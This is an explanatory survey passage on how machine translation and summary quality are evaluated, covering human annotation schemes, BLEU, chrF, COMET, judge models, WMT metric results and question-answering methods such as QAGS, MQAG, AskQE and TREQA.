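Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at a time, which cut scoring time by 31% and brought different annotators' scores closer together, but didn't make individual annotators more consistent with themselves. Some of the method's benefit may come from its clearer instructions. In a smaller trial that showed one translation at a time, the new instructions reduced the gap between annotators from 15.9 points to 13.4, although scoring took slightly longer.

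The format also affected how the human translation compared with the systems. When annotators saw one translation at a time, it came fifth of the ten, 4.9 points behind the best. When they saw three, it came third, 1.9 points behind. A translation lost about half a point on average when a stronger one appeared beside it. This effect is small, but the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart, so the researchers mix the systems at random.

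WMT first used contrastive ESA in 2026, according to Garland and Berger's *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes their entry in that year's contest for automatic scoring methods. Even with the time saved, people would need about 300 hours to score 20 systems' translations of 1,000 passages once, at 53.7 seconds per translation.

### Choosing the better translation

An annotator can also compare two translations without rating either. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators evaluate news translated from Chinese to English and from English to German. The translators used ordinary MQM, MQM with two translations side by side, and a choice of which translation was better, with ties allowed.

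When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it the same way in both 27% of the time with ordinary MQM, and 68% of the time when they saw the two side by side. For English–German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Agreement between annotators also rose but was still modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it went from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. The simple choice scored 0.24 for both language pairs, and Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than MQM.

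The same system won under all three methods in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the simple choice reversed the order, but by too little to be statistically significant. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the translators did the ordinary MQM in 2023 and the rest in 2024.

Song and colleagues suggest that a simple choice is hard because the annotator has to weigh accuracy against style without marking anything. Naming a single criterion may help. In *FiRE* (2026), three annotators chose the better translation by a stated criterion, and the paper attributes their strong agreement to the simplicity of the task.

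In side-by-side scoring, an annotator picks the better of two texts, much as in a multiple-choice test, but the model under test has to write its text. The annotator can see if it left out the island or made up a storm warning. Nobody has to prepare a key or distractors, and two equally good translations can tie. However, a simple choice doesn't show whether the winner is good, because the better of two poor translations also wins. Contrastive ESA avoids this problem by also scoring each translation.

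### Counting the content of summaries

The scorer of a summary also has to decide whether it covers the right points. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method for this in 2004. Several people summarise the same text, and annotators split their summaries into small units of content, much like the facts that van Halteren and Teufel counted in the Fortuyn summaries. The weight of each unit is the number of human summaries that include it. Suppose four people summarise an article about the storm:

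| Content unit | Weight | In the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| A storm stopped the ferries | 4 | Yes |
| The ferries serve the island | 3 | No |
| 200 passengers slept in the harbour | 2 | Yes |
| Service resumes on Tuesday | 1 | Yes |
| The ferry company is losing money | 0 | Yes |

The weights of the model's four units total 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. The best possible four units would total 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, so the summary scores 0.7. The wording makes no difference, and a summary can score well without matching any one reference.

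This method takes a lot of human work, and later versions try to reduce it. In 2019, Ori Shapira and colleagues had crowd workers check summaries for only a sample of the units. In 2022, Yixin Liu, Alexander Fabbri and colleagues broke reference summaries into "atomic" units, so small that annotators would rarely disagree about whether a summary contained one.

The last unit in the table has a weight of zero whether the article mentions the company's losses or the model made them up, so the weights don't measure factual support. That needs a separate check, in which someone splits the summary into single claims and looks for each one in the source.

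That check proved difficult for both people and models. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work that needed more than ten crowd workers to reach some consensus. In one existing benchmark, they found over 7% of the samples were mislabelled because annotators had missed errors. They built a new benchmark, SummEdits, by carefully checking a few summaries and then making many small edits to each. Annotators had to judge only the edit, and their agreement rose to about 0.9. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored 8% below the estimated human level, and most of the others scored close to chance.

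More recent work, such as the 2026 comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, combines human ratings with automatic checks. The human summaries scored higher on factual support in both, which is more convincing than either result alone.

### Counting shared words

For years, the standard automatic scores were BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. BLEU calculates the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. ROUGE is similar but mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the summary.

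Suppose the reference is "The storm stopped all ferries to the island yesterday." One system writes "The storm halted every ferry to the island yesterday", which is just as good. Another writes "The storm stopped all flights to the island yesterday", which is wrong. Leaving out punctuation, these are the matches:

| Sequence length | "halted every ferry" | "stopped all flights" |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
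| Two words | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three words | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Four words | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| BLEU | 35 | 60 |

The wrong translation scores far higher because it changes only one word. These scoring errors partly cancel out over a large test set, so BLEU can still be useful for comparing whole systems. A related metric, chrF, counts shared sequences of characters, so it gives some credit for "ferry" when the reference has "ferries".

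Word overlap suits summaries even less, since even people's summaries of the same text share few words.

### Learned metrics, judge models and rubrics

A learned metric is a model that predicts the score a person would give. COMET, one of the best known, converts the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates a score from these using patterns learned from human ratings of earlier translations. A version called COMETKiwi works without a reference. These metrics can recognise a paraphrase, but they are less reliable on languages and kinds of text that were rare in their training data. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes translation systems that cover more than 1,600 languages. It says that such metrics need careful calibration across different kinds of languages, and that output in a rare language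 may look fluent but be unintelligible.

A general-purpose language model can serve as the judge without special training. The evaluator gives it the source, the translation and scoring instructions, and it returns a score. Judging a translation is harder than matching a short answer to a reference. Garland and Berger asked only for a score, without a list of errors or a justification. Scoring all of the WMT26 test data took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens.

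A rubric gives the judge a written list of criteria to mark one by one. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) introduced TransRubric, in which a judge model checks a translation for completeness, accuracy, terminology and whether it follows instructions. The judge lists each problem with its type and severity, as an MQM annotator would, and then gives a score from 0 to 100. A developer can see from the list why a translation lost points.

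The criteria can also differ from item to item. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models write multiple-choice options instead of choosing between them. Each model read a passage from a Chinese civil service exam and wrote one option that gave the passage's main idea and three misleading ones. A second model studied the exam's own options and wrote three sets of criteria for the right option and three for the wrong ones. A judge then marked each option out of 10 under each relevant set, and the researchers averaged the marks. Criteria like these can fit a passage much better than a general list, but they depend on how the exam's writers understood it, so a model with a different and equally good reading could lose points.

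### How researchers test a metric

To test a metric, researchers compare its scores with people's scores for the same translations. An ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores can mislead, because one unusually bad system can make a metric look accurate (*Mind Which Bird You Favour*, 2026). Pairwise accuracy avoids this by measuring how often the metric and the people agree on which of two systems is better, which guessing would get right half the time.

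This treats tiny and huge leads the same way, so WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, the researchers calculate a p-value from the human scores, which shows how easily chance could have given system A its lead. They calculate another from the metric's scores, and the metric gets one minus the difference between the two p-values. If the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.30, the metric gets 0.72 for that pair. If the metric strongly favours system B, with a p-value of 0.98, it gets 0.04.

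WMT also tests metrics on single passages. In 2025, it compared translations of the same source and checked whether the metric ranked them the same way as the annotator, including ties. Comparing translations of different sources would give a metric credit just for scoring translations of harder texts lower.

### Translation metrics in 2025 and 2026

Lavie and colleagues report results for 14 language pairs with references, and the table shows a selection. The last two rows are deliberately handicapped metrics that the organisers included as a check.

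| Method | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1, similarity in meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
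| Sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Judge models were best at ranking translation systems, but GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on single passages than a metric that doesn't use the source text. This may be partly because judge models often give several translations the same round score, which counts as an error if the annotator saw a difference.

The good results for chrF and BLEU surprised the organisers, who couldn't fully explain them. The passages were longer and harder than in earlier years, and the languages were more varied. In an interview with Slator, a trade publication, Lavie said that metrics built on older training data, particularly COMET, had done badly. Old metrics such as BLEU and chrF depend heavily on good references. On whole systems, BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 scored about 0.15 lower for three language pairs with poor human references than for those with excellent ones.

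A small lead in an automatic score is weak evidence that one system is better than another. Lavie and colleagues calculate that a system needs a lead of about 3 BLEU points before there is an 80% chance that human scores would also show a significant difference.

In 2026, stronger judge models did better on single passages too. *Hy-MT3* reproduces official WMT26 results for eight language pairs and adds TransRubric, which Tencent ran on the same data:

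| Method | Whole systems | Single passages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric with Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.920 | 0.744 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.920 | 0.735 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.884 | 0.510 | 0.697 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 | 0.575 |

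The figures for single passages aren't comparable with those from 2025, because WMT switched to a measure that also depends on the size of the differences between scores. In 2026, the best judges are clearly ahead of the older metrics. The choice of model matters much more than the rubric. With the same Gemini model, TransRubric was only 0.002 ahead of the official entry on average, while the much older Llama model was a worse judge than chrF.

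Tencent also ran TransRubric with two other judge models and compared it with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. TransRubric agreed with an expert-revised standard on which of two translations was better 59.9% of the time. The annotators averaged 54.7%, although three of them did better than TransRubric. TransRubric's scores for the same translation also varied much less over ten runs than ten people's scores did, though consistent scores can still be wrong.

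Summarisation seems to have no regular contest of this kind, so it is harder to say which automatic score for summaries is most reliable.

### Objections to judge models

Critics worry that judge models give too much credit to fluent writing. Lavie and colleagues found that automatic scoring methods, including judge models, can miss even complete failures, such as translations into the wrong language, dialect or script. They measured how well each method identified translations that an annotator had rated below 10 out of 100, using a score that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms. For Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, a second human annotator scored 78%, Claude 4 scored 61% and GPT-4.1 scored 39%.

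A simple program can catch many of these cases. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used three learned metrics to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, including 50 in Ukrainian that should have been in Belarusian. Lowering the scores of flagged translations removed them all from the selection, but nine of the 154 were false alarms because the program had mistaken Indonesian for Malay.

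Judges that compare two texts can also favour the first one or the longer one. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) uses a prompt instructing the judge to ignore labels, order and length, but this may not work. Asking again with the order reversed is a better safeguard, because it shows whether a judge always picks the same position, as Llama 3.2 did in the pronoun test by Ataee and colleagues.

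A judge model's bias towards its own output is harder to rule out. Jinming Yang and colleagues found it in advanced models as well as weaker ones, and Tencent's results contain a possible example. In Tencent's main comparison, TransRubric averages the scores of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Among models that reason before translating, TransRubric ranked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first, with 94.1 points to the runner-up's 92.1. A different judge, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked it fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two scoring methods differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove self-preference, but it is a good reason not to use a model as a judge in a comparison that includes it.

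A judge model can agree with people on most pairs of systems and still misjudge its own translations. If the judge is one of 20 systems being compared, its translations appear in only 19 of the 190 pairs, so it could get all 19 wrong and still be right on 90% of the pairs. Using judges from companies that have no system in the comparison is safer.

The wording of the prompt can also make a large difference. In 2023, Laban and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find factual errors in summaries, and it averaged 91.3% with plain instructions but 66.3% when told to act as a journalist. The best judges at WMT26 performed similarly, which suggests that strong models now give similar results with different prompts. Evaluators can also test their prompts against existing human scores. Garland and Berger did this and chose a setup whose verdicts on whether a translation was error-free didn't depend on one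 exact cut-off score.

Developers can game any automatic score by training their systems to raise it. Lavie and colleagues checked for this by excluding translation systems that might have been tuned on metrics. COMET-22's agreement with human judgements of whole systems then rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. Judge models may lose this advantage as developers start to optimise for them, and Tencent says it wanted an evaluation method partly to guide the development of its models. Lavie and colleagues advise against testing a system with any metric used in its training.

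Simply using a metric to pick the best of many drafts can have a similar effect, because the metric may mistakenly give a worse draft the highest score. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that choose their output this way, and says that the human ranking will replace it. When people scored the translations that Kanojia and colleagues had picked with metrics, some were as good as those of the strongest systems, but others were up to 17 ESA points behind.

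## Can short-answer questions be asked about the output instead?

An evaluator can let a model write freely and still grade short answers by asking questions about the model's text. Suppose a news article reads: "A storm stopped all ferries to the island on 3 March. About 200 passengers slept in the harbour, and service resumed on 5 March." A model summarises it as: "A storm stopped the island's ferries on 3 March, and service resumed on 4 March."

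A second model, the question writer, reads the summary and writes questions about it. A third, the reader, answers each question twice, once using only the summary and once using only the article. A program then compares the answers:

| Question | Answer from summary | Answer from article | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped the ferries? | A storm | A storm | Yes |
| When did the ferries stop? | 3 March | 3 March | Yes |
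| When did service resume? | 4 March | 5 March | No |

Two of the three pairs match, so the summary scores 0.67, and the last row tells the evaluator which fact is wrong.

The article has countless acceptable summaries, but it gives only one date on which service resumed. Asking about that date therefore restores most of the conditions that multiple choice breaks in translation and summarisation. A program can check the answer, and nobody has to pick a best summary as the key or write tempting bad ones. The model under test has to produce the text itself, normally without knowing the questions, so it can't work backwards from a list of options. The condition that only correctness matters is still not met, because it holds for the date but not for the summary as a whole.

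### Checking what a summary contains

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* introduced an early system of this kind, called QAGS. For a source X and a summary Y, its ideal score is

E over Q ~ p(Q|Y) of D( p(A|Q,X), p(A|Q,Y) )

Here p(Q|Y) is the probability that the question writer asks question Q after reading the summary. The other two are the probabilities that the reader gives answer A from the source and from the summary. D measures how similar the two sets of answers are, and E is the average over all possible questions. In practice, QAGS asks 20 questions, takes the reader's best answer from each text and averages the word overlap between the two answers.

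Scoring answers by word overlap gives partial credit for wrong dates. "4 March" and "5 March" share one of their two words, which earns 0.5, so the ferry summary would score (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83. Giving credit only for identical answers would fix this, but it also penalises harmless differences in wording. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, requiring identical answers reduced QAGS's correlation with human ratings of factual consistency from 0.55 to 0.46, though both figures were well above the 0.30 of the best word-overlap metric. On the very short XSum summaries, QAGS's correlation was only 0.17, against 0.13 for the best of the older metrics.

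A summary that copied the whole article would get a perfect QAGS score, because the reader would be answering from the same text twice. The researchers point this out and recommend combining QAGS with other metrics, because it doesn't measure fluency, readability or how much of the source a summary covers.

They also checked 400 of the questions about XSum summaries by hand. Fewer than 9% made no sense, but the reader answered 32.5% incorrectly when using the article. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but the program didn't count them as a match. This also happened when the reader was asked where mummified birds were found in Egypt. It answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary, which have no words in common.

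### Giving the reader a list of options

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *MQAG*, avoided comparing wordings by turning the questions into multiple choice. The summarising model still writes freely, and only the reader sees the options. For the date on which service resumed, the reader might give the four options these probabilities:

| Text | 4 March | 5 March | 6 March | 7 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
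| Summary | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Article | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

MQAG adds up the differences between the rows and halves the total, which gives a distance of (0.85 + 0.85)/2 = 0.85. The summary's score is one minus the average distance over all questions. If the other two questions have distances of 0.05 and 0.10, the score is 1 − (0.85 + 0.05 + 0.10)/3, or 0.67.

The probabilities also help to remove bad questions. If the reader spreads its probability over several options even when given the summary the question was generated from, the question is probably faulty. MQAG measures this spread with the effective number of options, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the reader's probabilities in bits. It is 1 when all the probability is on one option, 2 when it is split evenly between two, and 4 when it is split evenly among four. Dropping questions above 2 left 30 to 36 of every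 50.

The table gives correlations with human ratings for the version of MQAG whose question-writing model was trained on English exams from China. QuestEval is another question-based method, and BERTScore here measures how similar the summary and the source are in meaning.

| Summaries rated | QAGS | QuestEval | BERTScore | MQAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
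| XSum, small set | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| XSum, large set, supported by article | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| XSum, large set, true in general | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Podcasts, whole systems | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| News, whole systems | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

MQAG beat QAGS on all six sets of ratings and beat every existing method on four of them. It was best at ranking whole systems, where mistakes on single summaries partly cancel out. Its correlations of around 0.3 on XSum are too low to judge any one summary. It was also slow, taking about three seconds per question on an old graphics card, or two and a half minutes for a summary with 50 questions.

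### Finding what a summary leaves out

Questions written from the ferry summary can't reveal that it leaves out the stranded passengers. To find omissions, the question writer has to start from the article, and might ask "Where did the passengers sleep?", which the summary doesn't answer.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of question, with current open language models as writer and reader. Its coverage score is the share of questions about the source that the summary can answer. The ferry summary gets credit for saying when service resumed, even though the date is wrong. A separate consistency score detects the error. Answers with a similarity below 0.6 earn zero on this score, so "4 March" gets nothing, whereas QAGS would give it half a point.

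With the larger of two models, Kendall's τ between the coverage scores and human ratings was about 0.5 on both news and government reports. For the consistency scores, with word overlap as the measure of similarity, τ was 0.67 on news but only 0.12 on government reports.

Three people checked the questions and answers and found that 92% of the questions were about key information, but only 60% of the sets covered everything a summary should address. The reader found no answer in the text in about a quarter of cases, but an answer was there in one in eight of those. The choice of questions is the more serious problem, because people disagree about what belongs in a summary. An evaluator no longer has to choose one reference summary, but the question writer still has to decide which facts matter.

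Nguyen and colleagues then had a model revise the summaries using the unanswered questions. Among patent summaries with low coverage, the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.79. The new scores came from the same method that had supplied the questions, so they don't show that people would prefer the revised summaries. On scientific papers, revising all the summaries raised coverage but lowered consistency by about 6%.

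Another option is to use the same questions for every summary. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives a judge model a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, including whether any figures in the summary differ from those in the source. This avoids writing new questions for each summary, but the judge has to find any wrong figure without a question that points to it.

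### Reading tests on translated text

Researchers were using questions to test translations decades before language models could write the questions. In *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, Pfafflin (1965) gave readers IBM's machine translations of several passages from a Russian electrical engineering journal, and human translations of other passages from the journal's English edition. The readers answered comprehension questions and separately judged how clear individual sentences were.

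In *Application of the TOEFL Test to the Evaluation of English-Japanese MT*, Tomita (1992) had three commercial systems translate the reading section of TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, into Japanese, and gave the translated test to 60 Japanese students. The better the translation, the more questions the students should get right. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes a 1992 evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, that included both a comprehension test and a panel that judged fidelity to the original.

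Berka, Černý and Bojar (2011), in *Quiz-Based Evaluation of Machine Translation*, argued that someone reading the news or following directions needs the information more than a perfect translation. They wrote yes-or-no questions about short English texts and gave them to people who saw only a machine translation. These readers answered about 80% of the questions correctly. The quiz ranked the translation systems rather differently from the human ratings and automatic metrics at WMT in 2010, so a translation's usefulness may differ from its general quality.

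These tests were expensive to repeat because they needed people to write the questions and more people to answer them. In 2021, Krubiński and colleagues automated the process with MTEQA, which takes key phrases from a reference translation, generates questions about them, and checks whether they have the same answers in the machine translation.

### Checking a translation without knowing the language

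MTEQA needs a reference translation, which someone sending a translated message to a neighbour doesn't have. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a method for an English speaker who can't read the translation. A model lists the facts in the English source and writes questions about them. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the reader answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation. If the source says that a storm stopped the ferries and the back-translation says "flights", the two answers to "What did the storm stop?" will differ.

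The researchers first tried AskQE on ContraTICO, a set of COVID-19 texts translated from English into five languages, to which GPT-4o had added eight kinds of error. The average word overlap between the answers was 0.82 when the error was a spelling mistake and 0.50 when it changed the meaning.

Real errors were much harder to detect. On BioMQM, a set of medical translations with errors marked by professional translators, the overlap was 0.74 for translations without errors and 0.69 for those with critical errors. When AskQE compared the answers by meaning, its scores had a Kendall's τ correlation of 0.265 with the translators' judgements. This was the highest of the methods tested, but it is low for deciding whether to trust a particular medical translation.

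Ki and colleagues also simulated that decision by using each method's scores to accept or reject translations. AskQE agreed with the professional annotations 75.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a version of COMET that works without a reference. But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, agreed 74.2% of the time. AskQE wrote only 3.4 questions per translation on average, so this rule would have accepted nearly every translation. The 75.8% is therefore weak evidence that AskQE can spot a bad translation.

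A test with people gives better support. For *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), Ki, Duh and Carpuat recruited 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish and showed them 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance. Half were safe to share, according to bilingual annotators. The participants judged each translation without help, then again with one of four aids:

| Aid | Correct decisions (%) | Changed from right to wrong (%) |
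|---|---|---|
| Questions with both answers | 76.5 | 7.8 |
| Back-translation alone | 71.6 | 7.2 |
| Written assessment by Llama 3 70B | 69.3 | 13.3 |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7 | 10.0 |

The questions helped significantly more than the assessment, although the same model had produced both. They did not help significantly more than the back-translation alone, so part of the benefit may come from reading the translation in English. The bad translations contained deliberate errors, and the researchers had chosen examples on which annotators largely agreed, so borderline translations would probably be harder to judge.

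### Comparing translations of whole paragraphs

In *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used questions to compare translations of literary paragraphs. Their method, TREQA, can show the question writer all the competing translations. If one has "ferries" and another has "flights", the writer can ask about that difference. The reader then answers the questions from each translation and from the reference or the original. A small model trained on human judgements rates how similar each translation's answers are to those from the reference or original, on a scale from 1 to 5. The translation with the higher average rating counts as the better one.

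The researchers tested TREQA on 180 comparisons of translations from six languages into English, and on comparisons between Google Translate and human translators for German, French and Russian novels. The table shows how often each method preferred the same translation as an expert. Guessing would match the expert 50% of the time. The last three columns show results without a reference translation. TREQA's question writer saw the translations being compared in every test.

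| Method | Six languages, with reference | Six languages, no reference | German | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 62.2 | – | – | – | – |
| xCOMET | 61.7 | 55.6 | 53.3 | 41.3 | 54.7 |
| MTEQA | 43.3 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | – | 40.6 | 44.0 | 33.3 | 52.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | – | 51.1 | 62.0 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| TREQA with GPT-4o | 65.0 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 56.0 |
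| TREQA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 58.0 |

GPT-4o did better when it wrote questions than when it judged the translations directly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better judging directly on all three sets of novels. TREQA's best result, 65.0%, beat COMET by only five of the 180 comparisons. On the French novels, most methods disagreed with the experts more often than they agreed.

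The question writer was shown the translations, and the answer it supplied with each question was often copied from the first translation instead of the reference. When the researchers used those answers as the key, TREQA did very well if the better translation came first and worse than guessing if the poorer one came first. TREQA therefore discards the writer's answers and has the reader answer the questions again from the reference.

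Judge models have improved greatly since these tests. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of translations correlated at 0.73 or higher with those of native speakers in all five languages tested. Nobody seems to have compared AskQE or TREQA with judges that strong on the same translations.

### Errors that questions miss

Comprehension questions only test whether a translation contains the right information. A reader could tell what happened, when and where from the clumsy translation "The storm has stopped yesterday all ferries to the island", so it would pass, although a judge model can mark it down for its grammar. The questions also don't test tone, rhythm or word choice, which matter a great deal in a novel. A strong reader model may even answer correctly from a sentence that would confuse a person.

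Even factual errors can go unnoticed if no question covers them. If a summary has 20 checkable facts, one of them wrong, and the questions cover five at random, there is a 75% chance of missing the mistake. Some errors are also hard to turn into a question with a short answer. AskQE had difficulty with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small".

When a question finds an error, a simple average can hide how serious it is. On a ten-question test, a translated medicine leaflet with only the dose wrong scores 0.9, the same as one with only the manufacturer's address wrong. An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving important questions more weight, or by reading the mismatched answers as well as the score.

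Fernandes and colleagues found that questions can also contain the translation error they are meant to detect. Suppose a translation changes "ferries" to "flights", and the question is "Why did the flights stop?" The reader may answer "because of a storm" from both the source and the translation, so the translation gets full marks despite the error.
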